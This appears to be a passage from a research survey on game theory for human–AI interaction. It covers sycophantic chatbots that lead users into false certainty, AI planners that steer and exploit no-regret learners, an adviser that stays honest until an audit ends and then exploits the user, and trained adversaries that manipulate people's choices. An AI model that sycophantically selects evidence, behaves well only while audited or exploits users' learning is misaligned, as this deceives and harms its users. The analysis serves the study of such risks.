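More steps of reasoning correct a level-k mistake but not a cursed one. In an example of Cohen and Li's, an informed player joins a venture only when conditions are good, which they are three times in four. A second player, who can't see the conditions, gains 1 by entering if the first is in. If the first is out, the second player loses 1 by entering in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Since the first player stays out only when conditions are bad, entering is worth 3/4 - 5/4 = -1/2. A cursed player misses this connection and, if the first player is out, expects the average payoff from entering over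 all conditions, which is -2. Entering then seems worth 3/4 - 2/4 = 1/4. The cursed player therefore enters however deeply they reason, although a level-2 player would stay out under any assumption about level 0.

Warning people that an AI is biased should help those who are wrong about the AI, but it may do less for those who know how the AI behaves and fail to draw the inference. Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which people bid against computer players that copied the bidders' own past behaviour. The results count against the view that cursed people simply hold false beliefs about their opponents.

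### A chatbot that agrees with everyone

An assistant can also mislead the user when its objective doesn't favor any particular conclusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot whose only objective is to agree with the user. The paper responds to reports of people who became certain of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations.

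In the model, a claim is either true or false, and the user starts out thinking both are equally likely. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with the probability they currently give it.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and picks the report that most strengthens the opinion just voiced. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
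4. The user updates by Bayes's rule, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The naive user assumes that π is 0. The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports, starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learns about π and the claim together. One chatbot may invent evidence when sycophantic, while the other may only select from evidence it has seen.

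| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent evidence | Spirals rise from almost none at π = 0 to half of all conversations at π = 1 | Far fewer; above the impartial rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining |
| Chatbot reports only true evidence | Fewer than with invented evidence, but above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 | Fewer than for the naive user, but above the impartial rate from π = 0.2 |

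To separate the effects of sycophancy from those of falsehood, they also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random. This chatbot caused fewer spirals in the naive user than the sycophantic one did at every π above 0.

True evidence can mislead a user who doesn't know how it was selected. Suppose a naive user states a false claim to a fully sycophantic chatbot that reports only true evidence. Each piece of evidence has a 40 per cent chance of supporting the claim, but the chatbot has two pieces to choose from, so it finds a supporting one with probability 1 - 0.6², or 64 per cent. The user thinks the chatbot picked at random, so they treat the piece as ordinary evidence, lean further towards the claim, and become more likely to state it again.

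The factual chatbot caused more spirals in the informed user than the chatbot that invents things. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect when every report is true. Someone who has learned to watch for fabrication may be poorly prepared for a chatbot that selects which true facts to report.

### How often can a careful user become sure of a falsehood?

The naive user applies Bayes's rule correctly but to a false description of the chatbot, so the claim in the paper's title that even ideal Bayesians are vulnerable needs some care. A user with the right description can still become certain of a falsehood, but there is a strict limit on how often this can happen.

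Let O be the user's odds on the falsehood F, which start at 1. After message m, Bayes's rule multiplies them by P(m|F)/P(m|T), where T is the truth. The chatbot's messages really do arrive with probabilities P(m|T), so the average of the new odds is

O × Σ_m P(m|T) × P(m|F)/P(m|T) = O × Σ_m P(m|F) = O.

The odds are a martingale, meaning that their expected next value equals their present value. If each conversation stops as soon as the odds reach 99 to 1, the average odds across conversations are still 1. If a share q of conversations get that far, they contribute at least 99q to the average, so q is at most 1/99, or about 1 per cent. This limit holds however long the conversation lasts and however cleverly the chatbot selects its evidence.

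After the user voices the falsehood, the factual sycophant presents a supporting fact 64 per cent of the time, but it would do so 84 per cent of the time if the falsehood were true. A user who knows the chatbot is fully sycophantic therefore multiplies the odds on the falsehood by 0.84/0.64, or 1.31, after a supporting fact, and by 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, after a contrary one. The contrary fact is strong evidence because it comes from a chatbot that favours supporting facts. The average multiplier is 0.64 × 1.31 + 0.36 × 0.44 = 1, as it should be. The naive user multiplies by 1.5 and 0.67 instead, which averages 1.2. Their odds on the falsehood therefore grow by a fifth per round on average for as long as they keep voicing it, and the limit no longer applies.

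An impartial chatbot already comes close to the limit. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 or 2/3, so the user must see 12 more misleading pieces than accurate ones before the odds pass 99 to 1. In an endless conversation, this happens with probability (2/3)¹², or 0.8 per cent. If the user knows π, sycophancy can raise that probability by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

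If the user is unsure of π, the limit of 1/99 holds on average over the values the user considered possible. The rate can exceed 1/99 at some values if it is lower at others. This fits the informed user's results with invented evidence, where spirals become more common as π rises, then less common. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues that puts π between 50 and 70 per cent for leading models. If real chatbots were spread evenly over that range, and users began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the limit would be five times as high, or about 5 per cent. The limit also grows with the user's initial belief in the falsehood. Someone who begins with odds of 9 to 1 on the falsehood can reach 99 to 1 in up to 9 per cent of conversations.

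The large effects in the simulations, including the spirals in half of all conversations at π = 1, therefore depend on the user having a wrong model of the chatbot. The informed user's spirals don't depend on this mistake, but they are rare, and many would also happen with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues are right that even a small increase in spirals matters across a billion users. They also conclude that developers should not see spirals as a symptom of lazy or faulty thinking. This is fair to the naive user, who reasons correctly from a false belief about the chatbot. But that belief is then the main thing to correct, and correcting it removed most of the harm in the simulations.

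### When an AI on the user's side hides things

How a user reasons also affects what a well-meaning AI should do. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that has exactly the same payoff as the user, although only the user knows what that payoff is. Each may see things the other can't. The AI interferes with observation if it gives the user less information than it could have without making anything else worse.

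In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the AI knows which versions work with the rest of the system. The AI can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list, and its best policy is to remove every version that won't work. Each removal hides information, but the policy as a whole adds some, because a user who knows it can infer that the remaining versions are compatible.

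Emmons and colleagues prove that the AI and the user always have a best joint plan in which the AI's policy as a whole hides nothing. If the AI can talk freely to the user, or knows nothing the user doesn't, it doesn't need to hide anything in single actions either. They also show that a user who knows the AI's policy can form calibrated beliefs however much the AI interferes. The limit on false certainty also requires the user to know the AI's policy.

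These results assume that the user plays her part in the best plan. Suppose instead that she picks whatever looks best at the moment. The AI wants to learn whether she prefers machines built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, because it will later have to choose for her. Both machines on offer today are ordinary, so it would learn nothing from her choice between them. It can find out what she prefers by making one of them look like a graphics machine. A perfectly cooperative user could have signalled her preference through a prearranged code, such as picking the first machine, but people don't behave that way. A sensible remedy is to let her say what she wants. Emmons and colleagues prove that the AI no longer needs to disguise a machine when communication is free in both directions.

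Noisy choice gives the AI another reason to withhold information. Consider a user who must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. A perfect reasoner gets 4 on average with either. A quantal-response user with λ = 1 averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When the manual shows a difference of only 1, the user picks the wrong setting 27 per cent of the time. With the summary, the user always compares an expected value of 4 with 0, and picks the wrong setting 2 per cent of the time.

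In a simulation with 30,000 trials per setting, a user chose among five products. Each product's value was the sum of one part that the user could see and another that the AI might see. The AI could hide products but not explain why. When the user chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for the user. When the user chose more precisely, hiding too many products wasted what the user knew. When the AI had no information of its own, hiding products only did harm.

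Whether the AI should hide information is sensitive to its estimate of λ. In the example with two settings, a user with λ = 0.5 gets 3.71 from the manual and 3.52 from the summary, so the manual is now better. An AI that completely shared this user's goals but estimated λ as 1 would withhold the manual and leave the user worse off.

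## Can an AI exploit a user who learns from repeated contact?

A user who can't work out how an assistant chooses its advice can still learn from the results, by repeating what has worked and dropping what hasn't. How well this protects them from exploitation depends on how they evaluate those results.

### Keeping score

Let r_t(a) be what action a would have earned the user in round t, and let a_t be the action the user took. External regret is the user's shortfall from the best single action over T rounds, which a no-regret learner keeps small relative to T:

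R_ext = max_a Σ_t [r_t(a) - r_t(a_t)].

Swap regret is the shortfall from the best rule π for replacing actions with others:

R_swap = max_π Σ_t [r_t(π(a_t)) - r_t(a_t)].

Many simple learners keep a running total of what each action would have earned, and favour the action that has done best so far. Such a learner is mean-based over T rounds if it picks an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total trails another's by more than γT, where γ approaches zero as T grows. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that one standard mean-based algorithm keeps average external regret below 2√(ln k/T) with k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. With three actions, this limit is 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 1,000.

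### What a planning AI can secure

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how high a payoff a player who plans ahead can get against a learner. They compared this payoff with the Stackelberg value V, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy when the follower best responds.

The planner can get arbitrarily close to V against any no-regret learner. It plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses one must shrink to zero. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

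The AI does not have to announce a commitment for this to work, because the user learns its policy from the results. Lin and Chen prove a matching result for persuasion without commitment. In the adviser example, an adviser that cannot commit to a policy sells nothing in a single encounter, but it can sell close to 60 per cent of products to a no-regret user who sees how past recommendations turned out.

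Deng and colleagues also found that the planner's long-run average cannot exceed V if the two payoffs always add up to the same constant, if the learner has no swap regret, or if the learner has only two actions. The third condition works because, with two actions, low external regret guarantees low swap regret. The user in the quick-or-careful game has only two actions, checking and relying, so the provider can average more than 3.5 only against a user who does not meet even the no-regret standard.

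### How the trap works

A mean-based learner with three actions can lose this protection. Deng and colleagues prove this with an abstract game, which we can picture as a provider choosing between good and poor service. The user can rely on the product, leave for a rival, or keep the subscription but use it lightly. The table gives the provider's payoff, then the user's. The 0.1 stands for an arbitrarily small number in the proof.

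| | Rely | Leave | Use lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Poor service | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A provider that commits to a fixed mix of good and poor service cannot get more than 0. If service is poor more than half the time, the user leaves and the provider gets -2. If service is good with probability p of at least one half, the provider gets 2 - 4p from light use, which is at most 0, and 0 from full reliance.

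Suppose instead that the provider gives good service for 500 rounds and poor service for the next 500. The user always picks the action with the highest running total.

| After round | Total for relying | Total for leaving | Total for light use | What the user has just been doing | Provider's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | -500 | 0 | Relying | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | -450 | 0 | Relying | 0 |
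| 750 | -200 | -250 | 0 | Using lightly | 400 |
| 1,000 | -450 | 0 | 0 | Using lightly | 900 |

When service turns poor, the user keeps relying for 50 rounds, until the losses cancel the gains from the good period. Leaving would now earn 1 a round, but the running total for leaving still includes 500 rounds in which it would have been a mistake. The user therefore switches to light use, as the provider wants, and the total for leaving catches up only as the game ends. The provider averages 0.9 a round, which approaches 1 as the small payoff shrinks and the game gets longer.

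The user has earned 0 in total and could not have earned more by repeating any single action, so external regret is zero. Swap regret is 450, because the user would have earned 1 by leaving in each of the 450 rounds of light use. A user who best responded to the provider's plan throughout would have earned 550, so exploitation is 0.55 a round.

### Why separate records help

Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it took that action. When this user switches to light use, the record for light use contains only poor service. Leaving looks better almost at once, so the plan fails.

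To prove this in general, we can group the rounds by what the user did. Across the rounds where the user relied on the product, the provider played some mix of good and poor service. Relying must have been close to a best response to that mix, or the user would have gained by switching to another action in those rounds. The provider therefore earned an average of about V or less in them. The same reasoning applies to the rounds where the user left or used the product lightly, so the provider's overall average cannot be much above V.

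This limit can take many rounds to take effect. In an example from Hartline, the user loses only ε by choosing the action the AI prefers, while the AI gains 1. A user with an average swap regret of ε/2 can then give the AI 0.5 a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. The limit can also fail if the user has private information, such as how much they are willing to pay. Lin and Chen cite auctions and other games in which a planner does much better than V even against a no-swap-regret learner. This exception covers many conversations with an assistant, because the user knows things about what they want that the assistant doesn't.

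A limit on the AI's payoff also gives the user very little protection. Suppose the adviser deals with 1,000 products, and the user follows its recommendations as long as they have not lost money overall. The adviser reports honestly on the first 571 products, so an auditor who tested it on the first 500 would find it perfectly honest. It then recommends all of the remaining 429. On average, the user gains 171 from the honest advice and loses it all on the later recommendations. The adviser sells 600 products, the same number as under full commitment. Half of them are good, so the user ends with no swap regret, but a user who stopped following the advice after the first 571 products would have kept the 171.

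Adaptive regret is a stricter standard that detects this problem because it applies the external-regret test to every unbroken stretch of rounds, including the stretch after the adviser changes. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) note in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that some common algorithms meet this standard because old results quickly stop affecting their choices.

### What the planner has to know

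Forgetting quickly has a disadvantage for users, because it makes their responses easier to learn. Brown and colleagues study a planner that doesn't know the learner's payoffs and has to find its Stackelberg strategy by testing how the learner responds. They construct games in which this takes a manageable number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially many against a particular mean-based one. To see how a user with a long memory responds to a new policy, the planner must keep using that policy until it outweighs all the earlier rounds. If each test doubles the length of the history, 20 tests take about a million rounds.

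Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that steering can be impossible if the planner knows only that the learner has no regret. They describe two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the planner uses, some no-regret learner keeps the planner's payoff below the Stackelberg value, by a fixed amount per round, in one of the two games. Steering becomes possible in cases where the planner knows more about how the learner updates, because it can then estimate the learner's payoffs. A provider with records of millions of conversations may be able to learn how its users update. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) models a planner that receives advice about the learner's algorithm.

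A planner that knows everything must still compute a plan, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that this is hard for a broad class of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan in every game, even if the planner may randomise. Earlier hardness results covered only particular learning rules. But in zero-sum games, the planner does nearly as well as possible by best responding to the learner's current behaviour each round. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that the planner can still turn some of the learner's regret into extra payoff in these games, though the gain per round vanishes over time.

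The hardness result gives users limited protection, because a provider may find a profitable way to exploit them even if it never finds the most profitable one. The result concerns finding the optimal plan in worst-case games, and its proof uses games with many actions. The trap above has only two actions on one side and three on the other, and the provider's plan is to change its service once.

A planner that faces several learners at once may get less than the Stackelberg value. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners want to match each other, and the planner earns 1 if they settle on one option but 0 if they settle on the other. The learners can stay forever on the option that earns the planner 0 without regret. The planner can still secure what its best commitment would earn if the learners settled on the correlated equilibrium that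 is worst for the planner.

Manipulation is also harder to resist for a group of learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that several learners can jointly resist manipulation, but that guaranteeing this in every game is as hard as computing an approximate Nash equilibrium. Efficient no-swap-regret algorithms already exist, so if computing such equilibria is as hard as researchers believe, low swap regret for each user separately cannot guarantee that the group resists manipulation.

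### Why learning leads to correlated equilibrium

If the AI and the user both learn and neither plans ahead, their record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium when each player's average swap regret approaches zero. A mediator could draw a past round at random and recommend to each player the action they took in it, without revealing what the other did. Following this recommendation is optimal exactly when the player could not have gained by switching from that action to another in every round where they played it. The obedience constraint is therefore the same inequality as the no-swap-regret condition. The players don't need an actual mediator because their shared history links their actions.

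If the players have only low external regret, the record approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a weaker concept, in which each player does at least as well on average by following the mediator as by choosing one fixed action in advance, but might want to disobey after hearing a particular recommendation. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who always make the same throw, using each throw a third of the time, are in a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

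Neither result says that behaviour settles down. Play can cycle for ever while the overall record approaches an equilibrium.

The choice of concept for long-run use of an assistant therefore depends on what each side is doing. The last two rows of the table cover the case where the AI knows the user's payoffs and the user has no private information.

| How the user learns | What the AI side does | What to expect in the long run |
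|---|---|---|
| No swap regret | Also learns with no swap regret | A correlated equilibrium |
| No external regret | Also learns with no external regret | A coarse correlated equilibrium |
| No swap regret | Plans ahead | The AI gets about its Stackelberg value |
| Mean-based, no external regret | Plans ahead | The AI gets at least about its Stackelberg value, and sometimes much more |

In the quick-or-careful game, a provider that only learns ends up with the Nash payoff of 2, while one that plans ahead can get close to 3.5 from the same user. Brown and colleagues show that in almost every game where all Nash equilibria involve randomising, at least one side would gain by switching from no-swap-regret learning to its Stackelberg strategy. Correlated equilibrium is a suitable prediction for an assistant that adapts to its users without looking ahead, but a risky one if the company behind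 it can plan.

### Trained adversaries against people

People don't run any of these algorithms exactly, so the theorems can't show how easily an AI could steer them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this directly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They fitted a small neural network to people's choices in an ordinary version of a task, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this simulated person, and then tested the adversary on new participants online.

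| Task | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the left or right square | Which choices would earn a smiley face | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for equal choice |
| Press a key at common signals but not at rare ones | The order of the signals | 139 | They made 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner repaid | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

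In the task with two squares, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Always choosing the same square would have earned exactly 25 rewards, whichever square it was, so a person who chose the target every time would have had no external regret. A person can therefore meet the no-regret standard and still be steered between options that look equally good in hindsight.

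That result shows manipulation more clearly than exploitation, because the adversary aimed to influence choices, and the participants did not necessarily earn less. The investment task is closer to exploitation. In each round the participant received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round, much like the adviser that is honest for 571 products. Another adversary, trained by the same method to equalise earnings and tested on another 155 people, narrowed the earnings gap between the two sides.

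The adversaries worked much less well against learners they weren't trained for. One trained against a simple learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73 per cent of the time, but managed only 58 per cent against the simulated person. The adversary trained for people managed 55 per cent against the algorithm. This fits the theoretical finding that a planner needs to know whom it faces.

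*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up by George, Iyer and colleagues, looks for traces of such steering in people's choices. It fits a very small neural network to a person's record and calculates where their preference would settle if an option kept going unrewarded. Under adversarial rewards, this resting point moved from -0.24 to +1.11. If we read these numbers as log-odds, the probability of choosing the favoured option rose from 44 to 75 per cent. People's resting points beforehand predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of -0.60, and 36 per cent of people resisted.

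George and colleagues propose that auditors calculate this resting point for each user of a real system and flag unusual drift. An auditor would need detailed logs, which the provider usually holds, and a reliable estimate of how preferences drift without interference. Drift could also have an innocent cause, because a user who learns well should come to prefer an option that really has become better.

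These tasks resemble some parts of an assistant's work more than others. An assistant can time small rewards, such as praise or a quick, careful answer, to keep someone using the product, but it usually cannot control whether a laptop it recommended turns out to be good. The participants chose repeatedly between a few options, with a cent or so at stake, and saw the results at once. A user may wait years to learn whether financial advice was sound, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Users can also ask questions, consult other people or leave. An assistant can explain and persuade in words, and may know far more about the person than a record of left and right choices would reveal.

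## Which concept fits how people and machines actually play?

Experiments show that trained adversaries can steer people in simple tasks, but those experiments did not compare solution concepts. Comparing them requires a game in which each concept predicts a different outcome. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) designed such a game in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* and had people play it against three learning algorithms.

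### One game, four outcomes

In each of three experiments, 20 people recruited online moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h between -1 and 1, while a machine chose a number m. Each person saw a rectangle whose height showed their current cost, and tried to keep it as small as possible. They could not see what the machine was doing. The costs for the human and the machine were

c_H(h, m) = h²/2 + 7m²/30 - hm/3 + 2h/15 - 22m/75 + 12/125

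c_M(h, m) = m²/2 + h² - hm.

For a given h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. For a given m, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 - 2/15. Both conditions hold only at h = m = -0.2, the Nash equilibrium. If the machine always matches the person's action, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² - 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. The table adds two more outcomes and the costs calculated from the formulas.

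| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's own optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, updating its action m to m - α(m - h) at each step, where h is the person's action. At α = 0 the machine's action stayed at -0.2, and at α = 1 it copied the person's action at once. Each person faced seven values of α twice, in random order, for 40 seconds at a time. Play moved from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest, as the theory of update frequency predicts. The formulas imply that this shift nearly halves the person's cost and leaves the machine's unchanged.

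People did not need to reason strategically to get there. When the machine holds m at -0.2, the rectangle shows how the person's cost varies with h. When the machine copies the person, the rectangle shows the curve 0.4h² - 0.16h + 0.096. In both cases the person looks for the lowest point on a curve determined by the machine's algorithm.

The second machine followed a rule that set m as a straight-line function of h. To estimate how the person responded, it played pairs of trials in which the rules differed only by a constant, and measured how far the person's action moved per unit of movement in its own. It then switched to the rule that was best for it given that estimate, and repeated the process ten times. In theory this leads to a consistent conjectures equilibrium, in which each side's model of how the other responds is correct. Play shifted in that direction, but the shift was statistically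 significant only for the response rules, not for the actions. The shift favoured the person at the machine's expense, so a more accurate model of the user does not necessarily help the AI side.

The third machine achieved a much lower cost. It used rules of the form m = Lh, all of which pass through the outcome where its cost is lowest, with both actions at 0. It compared its costs under slightly different slopes L and adjusted the slope to lower them. The ideal slope is 5/11. Raising h slightly above 0 directly increases the person's cost by 2/15 per unit, but it also raises m by L per unit, and each unit of m lowers the person's cost by 22/75. At L = 5/11 the two effects cancel, so the person does best by staying at 0, which gives the machine its lowest cost.

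This is called a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader commits to a way of responding to the follower instead of to an action. By the end, the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, though its slopes had not fully reached the predicted value. The process took 20 trials of 20 seconds each, or less than seven minutes. The machine needed to measure only its own costs, so it never estimated what the person wanted. A provider that can vary how its product responds to users and track its own revenue could run the same kind of search.

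People did worse than when they led, but better than in the Nash equilibrium. They responded well to the rule they faced, so their loss is not exploitation in the sense used here.

All three experiments used the same payoffs and instructions and differed only in the machine's algorithm, so the algorithm determined the equilibrium. An analyst who knows both sides' payoffs but not how the machine updates cannot predict which of the four outcomes will occur.

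The evidence is stronger for the direction of each shift than for the exact end points. With 20 participants, finding no significant difference from a predicted point is weak evidence that play reached it. At α = 0, the experimenters had already set the machine to its Nash action, so the person only had to find a best response. Participants could also try the whole range of actions in seconds and get instant feedback, which someone choosing a pension with an assistant's help cannot do.

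Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, ran a similar experiment in which people moved a cursor in two dimensions. One group of 30 saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another group of 30 saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the AI's action stayed the same. Faster adaptation again moved play from Nash toward the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, but showing people the dots moved it back toward Nash.

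The dots show a player what to do if the other side does not react, which is how players reason in a Nash equilibrium. If a player followed the lighter dots, the AI would move too and the colours would change. When the AI adapted at a moderate speed, costs in this group rose instead of falling. More information about costs can therefore hurt users if it is based on the assumption that an adaptive system is fixed.

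Part of the shift may instead come from a difference in sampling rate. The software took 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the dots. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, it adapted two and a half times more slowly for the group with the dots, and slower adaptation by itself pushes play toward Nash.

### Does adding correlation improve the fit?

Analysts often have records of play but not the algorithm behind it, so they choose the concept that best fits the records. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* proposes a concept for this purpose and compares it with ordinary quantal response equilibrium on human and AI data.

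Let ρ(a,b) be the probability that player i takes action a while the other player takes b. For every action a and every alternative q, the concept requires

Σ_b ρ(a,b)[u_i(q,b) - u_i(a,b)] ≤ γ_i,a.

With γ = 0, this is the obedience constraint of a correlated equilibrium. A positive γ, called slack, allows a limited gain from disobeying. Many patterns of play usually satisfy the constraints, so the prediction is the one with the highest entropy, -Σ ρ log ρ, which is closest to uniformly random play. Each set of slacks therefore gives exactly one prediction.

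For the two drivers at the single-lane bridge, maximum entropy with zero slack predicts crashes in 15 per cent of encounters. A slack of 0.1 on the recommendation to push on raises this to 19 per cent, and a slack of 0.25 makes play completely random, with crashes in 25 per cent. Even with zero slack, the predicted crash rate is higher than the 11 per cent in the independent Nash equilibrium. Maximum entropy is a way to settle on one prediction, but the theory doesn't explain why drivers would play that way.

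The human data come from experiments with twelve two-by-two games that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. The AI data are 201,600 single decisions in the same games by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the mini version of each, all now older models. The table shows the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed frequencies of joint actions, where zero is a perfect fit.

| Players | Sets of data | Correlated quantal response | Ordinary quantal response |
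|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Two AI models | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI model | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The new concept reduces the average distance by 57 per cent for pairs of people and 3 per cent for pairs of AI models, but the ordinary concept fits 11 per cent better when a person is paired with an AI model.

This last comparison does not test whether people and AI systems correlate their actions, because no person in the data played against an AI. The researchers multiplied the frequency with which people chose each action by the frequency with which a model chose each of its own. If people choose Up 60 per cent of the time and a model chooses Left 70 per cent of the time, the constructed data have Up and Left together 42 per cent of the time. Multiplying the frequencies rules out any correlation, and ordinary quantal response also assumes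 there is none.

The AI pairs had little opportunity to correlate either. Each model made a single decision without any history, shared signal or knowledge of which model it faced, and the researchers formed some of the pairs afterwards. The two models' choices could be linked only through features their prompts shared, such as the order of the options. The human pairs did interact, but pooling groups with different habits can create correlation in the data even if no pair coordinated.

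The twelve games are also poorly suited to testing for correlation. In each one, the new concept with zero slack gives the same prediction as the mixed Nash equilibrium, so a mediator would add nothing.

A more likely reason for the better fit is the new concept's flexibility. A two-by-two game has four joint outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers to explain. The new concept has four slacks to explain them, while ordinary quantal response has one precision parameter. The slacks can only tilt play toward better replies, so they cannot reproduce every pattern, but they can fit a wide range. The comparison also scores each concept on the same data used to fit it, which favours the more flexible one.

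The paper also reports a fairer comparison, using a version with a single slack for both players and all actions. Its average distance from the human data is 0.0072, still below the 0.0093 of ordinary quantal response, but it fits better in only six games, worse in five and equally well in one. The evidence for noise is much stronger than the evidence for correlation, since the Nash equilibrium's distance from human play is 0.085, about nine times that of ordinary quantal response.

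Larger games are a harder test of the concept, because a five-by-five game has 24 free probabilities and only ten slacks. The new concept had the better average in six of seven larger games between AI models, but in two of those six the fits of ordinary quantal response must have failed. Their reported distances are 10.6 in a game with nine outcomes and 7.4 in one with 25. Purely random play is a special case of quantal response, and its distance can't exceed ln 9 (about 2.2) in the first game or ln 25 (about 3.2) in the second, so a best-fitting version can't exceed those limits either. The new concept did better in four of the other five games, and also in a three-player game, with a distance of 0.50 against 0.63. The models again decided separately, so the gains probably come from allowing different mistakes for different actions.

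Neither concept describes the AI models well in the two-by-two games. The error of ordinary quantal response is 26 times as large for their play as for human play. An analyst who models both sides of a conversation with a concept that fits people may therefore be wrong mainly about the AI.

### How people play against a language model

People may also change how they play when they know the other side is an AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested this with a contest in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. In April 2024, 72 students played in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

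Students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against language models. The share who guessed zero, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 4 per cent against people to 15 per cent against the models. Of the 11 students who guessed zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize.

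Both expectations were wrong, because the models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, each guessed 50. In level-k terms, students who guessed zero treated a level-0 opponent as an unlimited reasoner. The mistake didn't hurt their result, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone played against people first, so some of the drop may reflect practice. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the relevant game against people was the first one played, the gap shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in zero guesses was somewhat more robust. These students also formed their expectations in 2024, and people who have used later models may have different ones.

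In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and let people talk to it. Their 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each round. Each side got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got 0.

Both lasting cooperation and permanent defection are equilibria of this game. If each player responds to a defection by defecting forever, a player who defects gains 7 points now but loses 13 in every later round, or 52 over the four further rounds expected on average. But if each expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating. Nash equilibrium does not determine which outcome will occur, and non-binding messages between the players may decide it.

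Participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without chat. A single conversation before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 per cent.

Chat changed people's play much more than the AI's. Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of games, while people did so in 50 to 65 per cent. GPT-5.2's play was closest to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Over a game of average length against tit-for-tat, a person can expect 105 points by always defecting and 150 by always cooperating. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of participants always defected without chat. Those people were not best responding to the AI they faced, so a Nash model with correct beliefs would have described them badly. With chat, unconditional defection almost disappeared.

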